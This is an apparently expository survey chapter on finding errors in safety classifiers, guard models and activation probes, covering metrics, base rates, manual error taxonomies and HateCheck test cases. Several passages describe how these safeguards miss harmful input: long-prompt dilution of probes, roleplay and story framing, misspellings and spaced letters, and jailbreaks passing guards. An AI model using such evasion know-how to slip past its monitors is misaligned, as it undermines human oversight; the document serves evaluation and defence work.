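# Manual Error Analysis and Automated Search for Finding Failures in Safety Classifiers

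## Safety classifiers, their errors and four ways to find them

A safety classifier is a model that labels text as harmful or harmless under a stated policy. Online platforms run safety classifiers on comments and posts, and may hide or delete a flagged message or send it to a moderator. Companies that offer language models use classifiers to stop a request for help with a weapon or a fraud before the model answers, or to stop the answer before the user sees it. These services handle too much text for people to review it all. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports a peak load of 500 million requests a day for Perspective API, a comment-scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw.

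Safety classifiers sometimes wrongly flag comments, which silences their authors, and sometimes miss threats, which then reach their targets. EU law now requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. But repairing a classifier also requires knowing which texts it gets wrong and what those texts have in common. Researchers have investigated this in four main ways: sorting the errors by hand, clustering them with software, running an automated search for inputs that cause errors, and studying what the classifier has learned internally.

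### Comment filters, guard models and probes

Jigsaw's Perspective API became the standard comment filter in research. It takes one short text, without the surrounding thread or any information about who is addressing whom, and returns a "toxicity" score from 0 to 1. Users choose the threshold score at which a text is flagged. The score can't be read as a probability, because Jigsaw scaled it against a collection that was half toxic, as Hartmann and colleagues explain, and no real forum has that proportion. Jigsaw also retrained the model without version numbers, so the same text could be flagged one year and not another at the same threshold. The service runs until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

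A guard model checks the prompts that users send to a language model, the model's responses, or both. Most guard models are themselves language models, so they can return more than a score. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, describes one that checks the user's prompt before the main model receives it. This guard returns a verdict of safe or unsafe, a policy category, a confidence for that category and any other categories that apply. The operator can then block a flagged prompt, log it, or send it to a larger model or a person. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues explain in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that Anthropic's guard checks the prompt and response together because some responses look harmless without the prompt that produced them.

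A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a language model's internal activations rather than on text. Activations are the numbers that the model computes anyway while it processes a prompt, so the probe adds almost no computation. The simplest kind of probe computes a weighted sum of the activations at each token (a word or part of a word), averages these sums over the prompt and compares the average with a threshold. Developers set the threshold according to which mistakes they most want to avoid. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built probes against cyber misuse and counted a false flag on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. At Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several text-based guards so that they flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.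 Their finished system uses a linear probe to screen every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a stronger second stage that needs more computation. On production traffic, the whole system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. This design saves computation, but a harmful exchange that the probe misses never reaches the second stage.

### Counting the errors

A false positive is harmless text that the classifier flags. A false negative is harmful text that it lets through. Both notions presuppose a right answer, and in practice the right answer is the gold label: the label a dataset treats as correct, which usually comes from human annotators and is sometimes wrong. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, had three people label each of 240,000 tweets from a single day and took the majority view. All three agreed on 93.4% of the tweets. That sounds comfortable, but only about 0.7% of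 the tweets were hateful, so the disputed tweets outnumbered the hateful ones by roughly nine to one. (Many of the disputes may have been over whether a tweet was offensive or neutral, which matters less here.)

Safety classifiers are evaluated mainly with three measures. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful. Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 messages, 1% of them harmful, and runs a classifier with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

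| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |

The classifier correctly flags 9,000 harmful messages, wrongly flags 9,900 harmless ones, and misses 1,000 harmful ones. Its precision is 9,000 out of 18,900, or 47.6%, so more than half of the flagged messages are harmless. Its accuracy, the share of all messages it labels correctly, is 98.9%. A classifier that flagged nothing would have slightly higher accuracy, at 99%.

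What drives precision down is the rarity of harm. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the relation, in which p stands for the share of harmful cases:

precision = (p × recall) / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate)

On a test set that is half harmful, the same invented classifier would have a precision of 98.9% instead of 47.6%. Abbasi and colleagues found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples in eleven published evaluations of detectors that flag hijacked AI agents. One detector they trained had an AUROC of 0.879. (AUROC is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) But at an attack rate of 2%, its precision was only 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

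Guard models also lose precision when harmful text is rare. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 of them on 79,331 texts, 54.7% of which were unsafe. The model with the highest recall, Qwen Guard, caught 84% of the unsafe texts at a precision of 69%. Those figures imply a false positive rate of about 46%, which would push precision below 2% on a stream with 1% harmful text. Ordinary traffic would surely produce fewer false flags than this benchmark did, because the benchmark's harmless texts all came from one collection and about four in five of them had toxicity scores between 0.3 and 0.5, just under the threshold for unsafe.

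Even whether a model flags too much or too little can depend on the test. Harsh and colleagues found that ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, missed 54.5% of unsafe texts, and they put it among the models that flag too little. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of reasoning models, reports that the ShieldGemma series flags far too much, with false positive rates well above its false negative rates throughout. The two tests used different texts and gold labels, and possibly different model versions. The overall rates don't show which of these differences accounts for the reversal.

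Totals don't show which kinds of messages a classifier gets wrong. Two classifiers could both produce the table above, with the same recall, precision and false positive rate, and need entirely different repairs. One might miss harmful messages more or less at random, while the other catches nearly everything in English but misses all 1,000 threats the platform receives in Swahili. The false flags could likewise be scattered over all sorts of messages or fall mostly on people who mention their religion.

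### Single errors and failure modes

When a classifier wrongly flags a harmless comment, it makes an error. Errors that recur and share a description or cause form a failure mode. Hartmann and colleagues recall an early example from Jigsaw's own tests of Perspective API, in which the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. The example was important because other harmless sentences that merely named an identity also scored as toxic. "Gay" had become a trigger word, which is a word common in harmful text that makes a classifier flag harmless text as well.

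Errors that fit the same description can have different causes. *ESCAPE* (2023), which presents a tool for inspecting model errors, defines systematic errors as failures over a group of inputs with similar meaning. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings*, set a stricter standard, that the errors in a group should be "wrong for the same reason". A group can meet only the first standard. For example, a classifier may wrongly flag some medical questions because they contain drug names and others because of their length, so a repair aimed at the drug names would leave the other errors in place.

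*HaloGuard 1.0* traces one group of false positives to its cause. An early version of the classifier gave near-certain unsafe scores to harmless sentences in non-Latin scripts, including the Chinese for "the weather is nice today", because the developers had translated only harmful training prompts into other languages. Script had become a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. The developers rebuilt the data so that every language appeared in both harmful and harmless prompts. The paper also separates two kinds of false positive that need different training data. Boundary false positives are harmless prompts close to a forbidden topic, such as a question about fire investigation. Baseline false positives are everyday prompts unrelated to any forbidden topic.

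Failure modes can overlap, so their counts need not add up to the number of errors. For example, *Agent MechSuits* (2026) sorts the errors of AGrail, a guard for command-line AI agents, into overlapping clusters. The largest clusters consist of harmless steps: reading logs, listing files, and deleting a file within a narrow scope.

Nobody was trying to cause any of these errors. For ordinary traffic, a recall of 90% means that one harmful message in ten gets through, and a random sample will give a fair estimate of that. An adversary, however, can keep trying and reuse whatever works, which may be so odd that no sample of normal traffic would contain it. A low error rate on everyday messages is therefore weak evidence about a determined attacker. Still, not every miss by a guard model is a disaster. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model give help that its developer meant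 it to refuse. As Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) explain in *SoK*, a survey of guards against jailbreaks, it succeeds only if the guard model lets it pass and the language model then complies.

### Distribution shift

Many failure modes appear only after release because of distribution shift, a difference between a classifier's training data and the data it later receives. For example, Kramár and colleagues trained a linear probe on short prompts, and it missed 13.69% of short cyber-attack requests. It missed 99.13% when the requests appeared among whole code repositories in very long prompts. The probe averages over all tokens, so a few harmful ones barely change the score when the prompt has hundreds of thousands of tokens.

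An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 87.88% of the long attacks when trained on short prompts and 1.34% when its training included long ones. A variant that took the highest average over small windows of tokens missed 3.03% without any long training prompts. The lack of long training prompts therefore caused the high miss rate only in combination with a way of combining token scores that could not handle long inputs.

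A classifier's input can also change while the texts stay the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the underlying language model without changing the probes or thresholds. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before, with AUROC never changing by more than 0.0058, but the scores had shifted relative to the threshold. A developer who monitored only AUROC would have missed the change. In the nine comparisons of the study's first phase, resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts returned the rate to its target.

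The evidence for comment filters is messier. Tonneau and colleagues ran public hate speech models on three kinds of data and measured average precision, which summarises precision over all possible thresholds. Average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, a suite of functional tests (short, clearly labelled cases grouped by the specific ability they check), 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random day of tweets. Part of the drop is due to the base rate, since hate is much rarer in a random sample than in a dataset collected to study it. But the models also performed worse in ways the base rate doesn't explain. Tweets that were offensive but not hateful took up 32.3% of the top 50 places in the models' rankings, and academic datasets emphasise different groups from those that users most often attacked that day.

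### The four methods

Sorting errors by hand requires gold labels and the classifier's decisions, but no access to the classifier's internals, so outsiders can do it. Someone reads the false positives and false negatives, notes what seems to have gone wrong in each, and groups them into an error taxonomy, a set of named categories with a count for each. The reader must decide whether the classifier or the gold label is wrong, and which category the text belongs in. The work is slow and can find only failures already in the dataset, but its categories can become functional tests for other classifiers.

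Clustering automatically groups texts by similarity so that error rates can be compared between groups. It requires many texts, from a dataset or from live traffic, and software that turns each text into a list of numbers. *SEAL* (2022) describes a tool that clusters the texts on which a classifier does worst and, where gold labels exist, marks the clusters as false positives or false negatives. Without labels, one can still compare how often the classifier flags each group. A person or a language model then has to identify what the texts in each group have in common, and can get this wrong. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) cites a finding that models that do badly on a discovered group often do not do badly on the full set of examples of the same concept.

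Automated search is software that generates or alters inputs and keeps those the classifier gets wrong. It needs query access, the ability to submit texts and see the classifier's decisions, and it can find failures that no dataset contains. It is a form of red teaming, in which people or software deliberately try to make a system fail before real adversaries do. The search produces a set of failing inputs and a success rate. Its weak point is judging which inputs are real failures, because a newly generated text has no gold label and altering a text can change its correct label. If the judging is lax, the search will report correct decisions as failures. When Kramár and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful requests, they used a second automated check to catch rewrites that were no longer harmful.

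Studying a classifier's internals requires access to its weights or activations, so it is usually done by the developer or on an open model. Researchers train linear probes on the activations, or use tools such as sparse autoencoders to split them into features that people can try to interpret, and look for features that correlate with a flag. The result is a proposed explanation, for instance that the classifier relies on a shortcut. The name a person gives a feature is a guess until someone changes the text or the activations and checks whether the classifier's decision changes too.

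Published studies often use these methods in sequence. Tonneau and colleagues ran functional tests, compared the results with live data and then read the errors. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), a study of image classifiers, people look at clusters of errors and form hypotheses about what the model gets wrong, which the researchers then check. The comparison condition is a random sample of errors. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* also treats clustering as a source of hypotheses that need separate validation. It matters which method found a failure and which only confirmed it, but researchers do not always distinguish the two.

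### Questions for every case

Five questions make cases comparable across methods. The benchmark by Harsh and colleagues shows what each can bring out.

1. Where did the inputs come from? Theirs came from four public datasets, and a single one supplied all the harmless texts. The source can settle in advance which errors are visible. The European Commission reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally, but a collection of appeals, however large, will contain hardly any false negatives, since the author of a missed threat has no reason to complain.

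2. What counted as an error? Disagreement with the gold label, as usual. For most of the texts, though, that label was a Perspective API score cut at 0.5, so a guard model could "fail" by disagreeing with another classifier.

3. What did the method find? Threats were the hardest category, with an average recall of 43%, and self-harm the easiest, with 78%.

4. What could it not have found? Anything that shows up only in responses or in languages other than English, because the test covered English prompts alone. Nor could it have found a failure mode that cuts across its eight harm categories, such as one tied to the length of a text.

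5. Did anyone test the proposed cause? Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, missed 18.9% of harmful texts in the categories that Harsh and colleagues call explicit and 83.0% in those they call implicit, and they suggest that it relies on keywords. They did not test this, and their own figures sit badly with it: the model's worst category was profanity, where it missed 87.9%, and profanity is exactly where a keyword matcher ought to do well. Perhaps the policy behind Llama Guard does not forbid swearing. Perhaps the datasets are to blame, since the profanity came from a different collection than the self-harm texts, with labels made in a different way. Rewriting the same harmful messages with and without the telltale words would have been a start.

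## Sorting misclassified comments and prompts by hand

*Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification* (van Aken, Risch and colleagues, 2018) is an early study that sorted a safety classifier's errors by hand and counted each kind. It used a dataset that Jigsaw had published for a competition, with 223,549 labeled comments from the discussion pages of English Wikipedia. Annotators had marked 9.6% of the comments as toxic, which Jigsaw defined as rude or unreasonable enough to be "likely to make you leave a discussion".

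Van Aken and colleagues trained twelve classifiers, from logistic regression on short strings of letters to several types of neural network, and then trained an ensemble to combine their predictions. The ensemble was only slightly better than its best member, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.791 against 0.783. But its errors were more informative than a single classifier's, because a comment that the ensemble got wrong was probably hard for every method of the time.

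For the toxic label, the ensemble produced 1,794 false negatives and 1,581 false positives. The researchers drew 200 of each at random. They sorted these errors, starting with categories from six earlier papers and adding more as they read, such as one for comments that quote or mention someone else's abuse. They also ran the classifiers on 24,783 labelled tweets and read every error on the hate speech label, 55 false negatives and 58 false positives.

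| | Wikipedia | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| **False negatives** | | |
| Doubtful gold label | 23% | 9% |
| No swear words | 50% | 18% |
| Rare or misspelled words | 30% | 43% |
| Rhetorical question | 21% | 10% |
| Metaphor or comparison | 16% | none |
| Sarcasm or irony | 11% | none |
| **False positives** | | |
| Doubtful gold label | 53% | 10% |
| Swear words | 60% | 77% |
| Quotation or reference | 17% | 8% |
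| Rare or misspelled words | 8% | 17% |

Half of the missed Wikipedia comments contained no common swear word. One of them was "she looks like a horse", which is an insult only to a reader who knows what the comparison implies. Many of the harmless comments that the ensemble flagged did contain swearing. In one, the author apologized and used a rude word for himself. In another false positive, an editor repeated an antisemitic comment when reporting that they had deleted it.

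The categories overlap, so a rhetorical question with a misspelled word and no swearing counts in three categories. The percentages are also calculated from different totals. The researchers left comments with doubtful labels out of the other categories of false negatives. If they did the same for false positives, the 60% with swear words applies only to the 94 or so comments whose labels they accepted. That would be about 56 comments, or 28% of the 200, and doubtful labels would be by far the largest category.

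### From comments to prompts

Eight years later, in *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) did a similar analysis of the small guard model of the same name from Fastino Labs. They read a subset of its errors on five public prompt collections. Many of the false positives would have fit the 2018 categories. GLiGuard flagged harmless prompts that used words such as "charge" or "punish" innocently, and questions that only touched on a sensitive subject, such as one about whether to ask someone on a date. It also flagged a request for marketing help that opened with a phrase common in jailbreaks.

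The false negatives had changed more. Several were harmful requests set inside long stories or framed as roleplay, in which the user asks the language model to speak as a character. Others asked for misinformation as if it were an ordinary writing task. Commenters on Wikipedia's discussion pages in 2018 had no reason to write like this, because they had no language model to persuade. A comment filter only has to detect text that is itself abusive, while a guard model must also detect polite requests whose answers would do harm.

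Trigger words have also changed, from mostly swear words in 2018 to ordinary words with violent or criminal associations in GLiGuard's case. Some newer classifiers also flag harmless text with no obvious trigger word. In *Exploring ChatGPT for Toxicity Detection in GitHub*, Mishra and Chatterjee (2023) had GPT-3.5 label 1,597 comments from software projects, and then they read all 106 of its errors. They put 23 of these in a category for flagged comments without explicitly offensive language, such as one telling a user that he had nobody to blame but himself.

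Zaratiana and colleagues give examples but no counts, and don't report how many errors they read or how they chose them, so it is hard to tell how common each category of error has become. GLiGuard predicts a harm category as well as whether a prompt is safe, and it flags the prompt if either prediction points to harm. Adding the category rule lowered the F1 score on one of the five collections from 73.0 to 69.0. The rule can only add flags, so the loss must come from extra false positives. Some of the false positives in the error analysis may therefore be due to this rule rather than to trigger words, and reading the prompts would not reveal which ones.

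Rare and misspelled words, which appeared in 30% of the missed Wikipedia comments, remain a problem in recent work. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied posts about otome games, romance games aimed mainly at women, on the Chinese platform Weibo and on Reddit. Its best classifiers, general language models given a written definition of toxicity and five examples, still missed 20% of the toxic posts on Weibo and 22% on Reddit. The missed Weibo posts often contained abbreviated swear words, allusions to Chinese culture, or words replaced by others that sound the same. The missed Reddit posts more often involved sarcasm or slang specific to the games. The Reddit classifier also wrongly flagged swearing used only for emphasis, an error that the 2018 study found too.

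Van Aken and colleagues suggested training on more text to handle rare words. Language models have since been trained on far more text but still miss in-group insults, possibly because communities keep inventing new ones, sometimes to avoid moderation.

### Wrong and disputed gold labels

In the analyses of Wikipedia comments, GitHub comments and GLiGuard's prompts, the readers decided that many of the apparent errors were correct classifications. They judged 53% of the Wikipedia false positives to be correct, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points for a sample of 200. Mishra and Chatterjee attributed 46 of their 106 errors to mistakes by the people who labelled the data. If all 46 were false positives, GPT-3.5's true precision on those comments was 72% instead of 49%.

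Harmless comments outnumber toxic ones by about nine to one on Wikipedia, which helps explain why doubtful labels are more common among the false positives than among the false negatives. Suppose annotators mark 100,000 comments as harmless but overlook the toxicity of 1% of them. Then 1,000 toxic comments have the wrong label. A good classifier will flag most of these, and each correct flag will count as a false positive. As a classifier improves, wrong labels will account for a larger share of its false positives.

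The examples from *GLiGuard* show that a label can be doubtful for different reasons. Some labels are plain mistakes. One benchmark marked a request to find a hit man as safe, and another prompt was labelled unsafe because it asked for Frodo Baggins's driving licence number. Some depend on missing context. "Are you doing well today?" was labelled unsafe because annotators had judged the whole conversation, while the guard model received only that sentence. Others reflect a disagreement about policy. All the false negatives that the researchers examined from OpenAI's moderation dataset were personal accounts of injuries or self-harm, and whether a classifier should flag them depends on what the operator wants to prevent.

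Missing context seems to matter less for posts that people wrote to stand alone. Zhang and colleagues labelled posts from 200 discussions again, this time with the whole thread in view. The new labels agreed closely with the old ones, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce; 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

Letting developers decide which of their classifier's errors count is risky. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a more formal procedure, in which reviewers classified each failure as a genuine error, a wrong label, or a case too ambiguous to settle. The developers then corrected the wrong labels, left the ambiguous cases unchanged, and recalculated the scores. But the reviewers applied HaloGuard's own written policy, while the benchmarks' annotators had followed other policies. A label can be right under one policy and wrong under another, so the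 corrected score partly measures how well the model follows its developer's rules.

Hiding the classifier's decision from reviewers removes one source of bias. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) used an automated evaluator to classify whether a language model's response showed a successful jailbreak, and its labels differed from human labels on 84 responses. Reviewers relabelled those responses without seeing the evaluator's label or the original human label, and changed 18 of the 84 human labels (21%). This is well below the 43% in the GitHub study, but the tasks differ too much to attribute the whole difference to blind review.

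A review of this kind, blind or not, can only make a classifier look better. The reviewers reread only the texts on which the classifier and the label disagree, and every label they correct removes an error from the classifier's count. They never see the texts on which the classifier and the label agree but are both wrong. For example, if an annotator overlooked a veiled threat and the classifier also missed it, the miss is counted as a correct decision. Such cases are probably common when the classifier learned from the same annotators' labels, as the Wikipedia ensemble did, because it can learn their mistakes. To find such cases, someone would also have to reread a random sample of the decisions that appear correct.

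### What a sample of 200 errors can show

Researchers usually read only a sample of the errors. If a failure mode accounts for a share p of all errors, the probability that a random sample of n errors contains at least one example of it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of all errors | 50 errors read | 200 errors read | 1,000 errors read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 39% | 87% | over 99.9% |
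| 0.1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |

Someone who reads 200 errors will almost certainly see a failure mode that makes up 5% of errors and will probably see one that makes up 1%, but will most likely miss one that makes up 0.1%. For a 95% chance of seeing that last one, they would need to read about 3,000 errors, which is more false negatives than the Wikipedia ensemble produced.

These figures are also optimistic, because readers rarely recognize a pattern from one example. If a reader needs to see three similar errors before creating a category, the chance of finding a failure mode with a frequency of 1% in a sample of 200 falls from 87% to 32%.

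Rare failure modes can be serious. Annotators had marked only 689 of the 223,549 Wikipedia comments as threats. If the ensemble consistently missed one kind of threat, a random sample of its errors might include one example or none. Sampling errors separately for each type of harm would help, but only for types the dataset already labels.

Small samples also make the percentages less certain than they look. Zhang and colleagues had their language models identify the target of each toxic post as well, and found that 42% of the mistakes on Weibo (11 of 26 posts) were confusions between players and game developers. If those 26 are typical of all such mistakes, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 60%.

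Reading misclassified examples can't reveal failures on inputs that the dataset doesn't contain. The Twitter dataset, for example, was collected by searching for tweets with words from a list of hateful terms, so it contained little hate speech without them. Only 18% of the false negatives on Twitter had no swear words, compared with 50% on Wikipedia, and none of the Twitter errors involved sarcasm or metaphor. The classifiers might still miss sarcastic hate speech on Twitter, since the dataset may have contained hardly any. One remedy is to write new examples for each category of error, as was done for HateCheck's functional tests.

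### Testing the categories and their causes

An error taxonomy is more useful if another reader would sort the errors the same way, but published analyses rarely show this. Van Aken and colleagues report no measure of agreement. *Toxicity Ahead* (Imran, Zita and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that predicts whether a GitHub discussion will turn toxic. Two of the researchers independently read all 30 errors made by the system's best version, then discussed them until they agreed on every category. They attributed 10 of the 22 false negatives to missed signs of frustration and similar subtle cues. The researchers measured their initial agreement when they labelled the data (kappa was 0.78 for toxic comments), but they report no such figure for the error categories. A third reader might have sorted the errors differently, even though these two reached consensus.

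Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Errudite*, tested whether other people apply a published error category consistently. They studied a model that answers questions about a paragraph of text, not a safety classifier. An earlier paper had sorted 50 of the model's errors by hand and called one category "imprecise answer boundaries", where the model gives roughly the right phrase but includes too much or too little. Ten people with experience of such models read the description and each wrote a search rule to find every error of this type. Their rules matched between 13.8% and 45.2% of all errors. One person allowed the answer to be off by up to two words or symbols at each end, while another required a certain degree of overlap with the correct answer. The participants were nonetheless very sure that they had reproduced the category, rating the accuracy of their groups at 4.8 out of 5 on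 average.

If a category as mechanical as this one can triple in size between readers, "sarcasm" and "nuanced toxicity" are unlikely to be more stable.

Even when a category is well defined, the feature it describes may not have caused the errors. Mishra and Chatterjee attributed four errors to lengthy phrasing and suggested that the cause was how language models split text into tokens. They may be right, but they did not shorten the comments to see whether the decisions changed. The 2018 categories raise a similar doubt. Half of the missed toxic comments had no swear words, but this doesn't show that the absence of swear words made the ensemble fail. If half of all toxic comments on Wikipedia have no swear words, the ensemble misses such comments no more often than the rest. To check, one needs to know how often the ensemble caught toxic comments without swear words, which a sample of only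 errors can't show.

Wu and colleagues found an explanation of this kind that failed when they looked at all the data. Four of their ten participants believed that distractors often misled the question-answering model. If the question asked for a person, for example, the model would pick the wrong person from the paragraph. The errors seemed to support this, since in 192 cases, or 5.7% of all errors, the model had given a wrong answer of the right type. But when the researchers included the questions that the model had answered correctly, they found that distractors hardly affected how often it failed. When the correct answer was a name, a date or something similar, the model got it exactly right 80% of the time, compared with 79% when the paragraph also contained another item of the same type. The participants who had believed the explanation gave it up or revised it after making similar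 comparisons.

To test the cause directly, the researchers also replaced the wrong answer in the paragraph with a meaningless symbol in each of the 192 cases and ran the model again. It now gave the correct answer in 91 cases and a different wrong answer in 56. In the other 45, it chose the same place in the text, which now held the symbol. The distractor therefore mattered in many of these errors, even though distractors in general did little harm. Reading the errors would not have revealed either result, and someone who had read only those 192 cases would have given the problem far too much priority. Researchers have since used similar rewrites to check whether trigger words drive the decisions of safety classifiers.

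### Coding rules and language models as coders

Defenders of manual analysis can reply that agreement and scale are both solvable problems. Clear rules make readers more consistent, and a language model can then apply those rules to far more text than people could read.

There is good evidence that written rules help annotators agree. When two annotators working with Zhang and colleagues first sorted toxic posts by their target, their kappa was 0.40. After they discussed their disagreements and wrote a codebook with eight groups, it rose to 0.84, and it was 0.82 when they labelled the remaining posts independently. The rules for toxicity were just as explicit. They treated calling a game's designers garbage as toxic, but calling its design garbage as harmless criticism. However, these figures measure agreement on labelling posts, and the study gives none for its categories of classifier error.

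Results from hand-sorting are comparable only if people apply the same rules each time. On the labelled posts, the two chosen classifiers had a precision of 84% on Weibo and 78% on Reddit, so 16% and 22% of the posts they flagged were harmless. When the researchers later sorted 100 flagged posts from each platform into direct hostility, aggressive disagreement and harmless posts, they counted only 2% and 4% as harmless. Aggressive disagreement was a new category that held 46% of the Reddit posts, and it probably included many that the original rules would have counted as mere criticism. The researchers also knew that a classifier had flagged every post they were reading.

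Language models vary widely in how well they match human labels. Zhang and colleagues had four models label the target of each toxic post and compared the results with human labels. On Weibo, accuracy ranged from 15% for a small DeepSeek model to 89% for DeepSeek-V3. On Reddit, DeepSeek-V3 reached only 74%, and GPT-4o mini did best with 85%. Changing the prompt also had a large effect, cutting accuracy on Reddit from 85% to 44%. The researchers chose their prompts and models on the same posts they used to measure accuracy, which tends to inflate the result.

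The two best models then labeled 620,045 posts. With that many posts, sampling error is almost zero, but the models' mistakes remain. A model that regularly mistakes attacks on developers for attacks on players will do so at the same rate in 600,000 posts as in 600. A hand-coded sample of 200 posts, with a margin of error of seven points, can therefore be more accurate than a machine-coded count of the whole collection.

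Some studies check automated coding against only a small number of hand-made labels. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (Choi and Kwon, 2026) examined language models that stuck to a normally safe action after new information had made it harmful. The study concerns models' choices rather than a classifier's errors, but the coding problem is the same. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, read 121 written explanations of such failures and labeled each for four features, such as whether the tested model had dismissed the new information as untrustworthy. The researchers compared its labels with 48 made by hand, and 47 agreed.

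That is 98%, but 48 marks at four per explanation would cover only 12 explanations, so a rare feature could easily be missing. The coder marked about seven of the 121 explanations as appealing to an inviolable moral principle, so 12 explanations would contain fewer than one on average. A coder that never recognised this feature could have scored just as well. Choi and Kwon also warn that using language models both to write the scenarios and to classify the failures may introduce shared biases. In their study, Gemini 3 Flash did both.

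## HateCheck's test cases built from interviews and past errors

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) wrote their own texts for *HateCheck* to find failures that existing datasets hardly cover. Their English test suite has 3,728 short cases in 29 functional tests. For example, one test contains direct threats, and another contains reclaimed slurs (slurs that members of a group use for themselves).

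### Choosing what to test

The researchers began with a list of 59 abilities that a hate speech classifier should have. They drew some from published research, including error analyses. For instance, they cite van Aken and colleagues for the tests on harmless swearing, hate phrased as a question, quoted hate, misspellings and letters replaced by numbers. They also interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American NGOs, most of which monitor and report online hate. Hardly any of the interviewees had a technical background, but most had been targets of online hate themselves. The interviewers asked open questions, such as what moderation systems get wrong, then looked for themes in the answers and turned them into abilities to test.

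The paper lists the sources for each test, and only three rest on interviews alone: threats phrased as general statements about what should happen to a group, hate introduced as an opinion, and words with a missing letter. An interviewee had described the first two as ways to avoid legal trouble. Perspective API later caught at least 98% of the cases in both. The interviews were probably more useful for showing which known failures mattered most to people who deal with moderation every day than for producing tests on their own.

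Of the 59 abilities, the researchers kept 29 that they could check with single English texts and labels that hardly anyone would dispute.

### Writing and checking the cases

Most cases come from templates. A sentence with a gap for the name of a group yields seven cases, one each for women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. The researchers made 3,495 cases from 460 templates and wrote another 406 individually. Ten trained annotators then labelled all the cases, with five assigned to each. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement for more than two annotators, was 0.93. In 22 cases, fewer than four of the five annotators agreed with the intended label. The researchers removed these and all other cases from the same templates, 173 in total, so that every group would still appear equally often.

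These labels are much more reliable than those on the Wikipedia comments that van Aken and colleagues read. However, the number of cases makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A test with 140 templated cases contains only 20 different sentences in seven versions each, and a classifier that misclassifies one version will often misclassify the other six.

### Contrast pairs

Eighteen of the tests contain hateful cases and eleven contain non-hateful ones. The researchers made each non-hateful case by changing a hateful one as little as possible, for example from "I hate immigrants" to "I love immigrants". A classifier that reacts only to the word "immigrants" gives both sentences the same label, so it gets one wrong in every such pair and its accuracy on them is 50%.

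A classifier that flags every sentence containing a neutral word for a marginalised group could do well on a collected dataset. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) found that 85% of such sentences in HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts, were labelled as hate. The classifier would be right about 85% of them without having learned anything about hate beyond a list of groups.

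Other pairs depend on grammar. "No Muslim deserves to die" shares most of its words with a death threat, but "No" reverses the meaning. A classifier has to flag the threat and pass the negated version to show that it accounts for the negation.

### The first results

Röttger and colleagues tested four classifiers in December 2020 and January 2021. Two were versions of BERT, an early language model from Google, which they had trained on public collections of labelled tweets. The smaller collection was the one van Aken and colleagues used. The other two were commercial services: Perspective API, using its score for identity attacks with a threshold of 0.5, and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table gives the percentage of cases each classifier got right.

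| | BERT, 25,000 tweets | BERT, 100,000 tweets | Perspective API | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All hateful cases** | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| Direct threats | 87.2 | 75.9 | 100.0 | 4.5 |
| Hateful slurs | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Spaces between letters | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 | 22.5 |
| Letters replaced by numbers | 48.0 | 43.9 | 68.2 | 16.2 |
| **All non-hateful cases** | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |
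| Negated hate | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Counter speech that quotes hate | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |

Perspective API caught every direct threat, but it also wrongly flagged 128 of the 133 sentences that negated hate. The two BERT models made the same mistake nearly as often. Altered spelling caused the classifiers to miss hate instead, because they no longer recognised some of the hateful words. When spaces were added between the letters, both BERT models missed more than half of the hateful cases.

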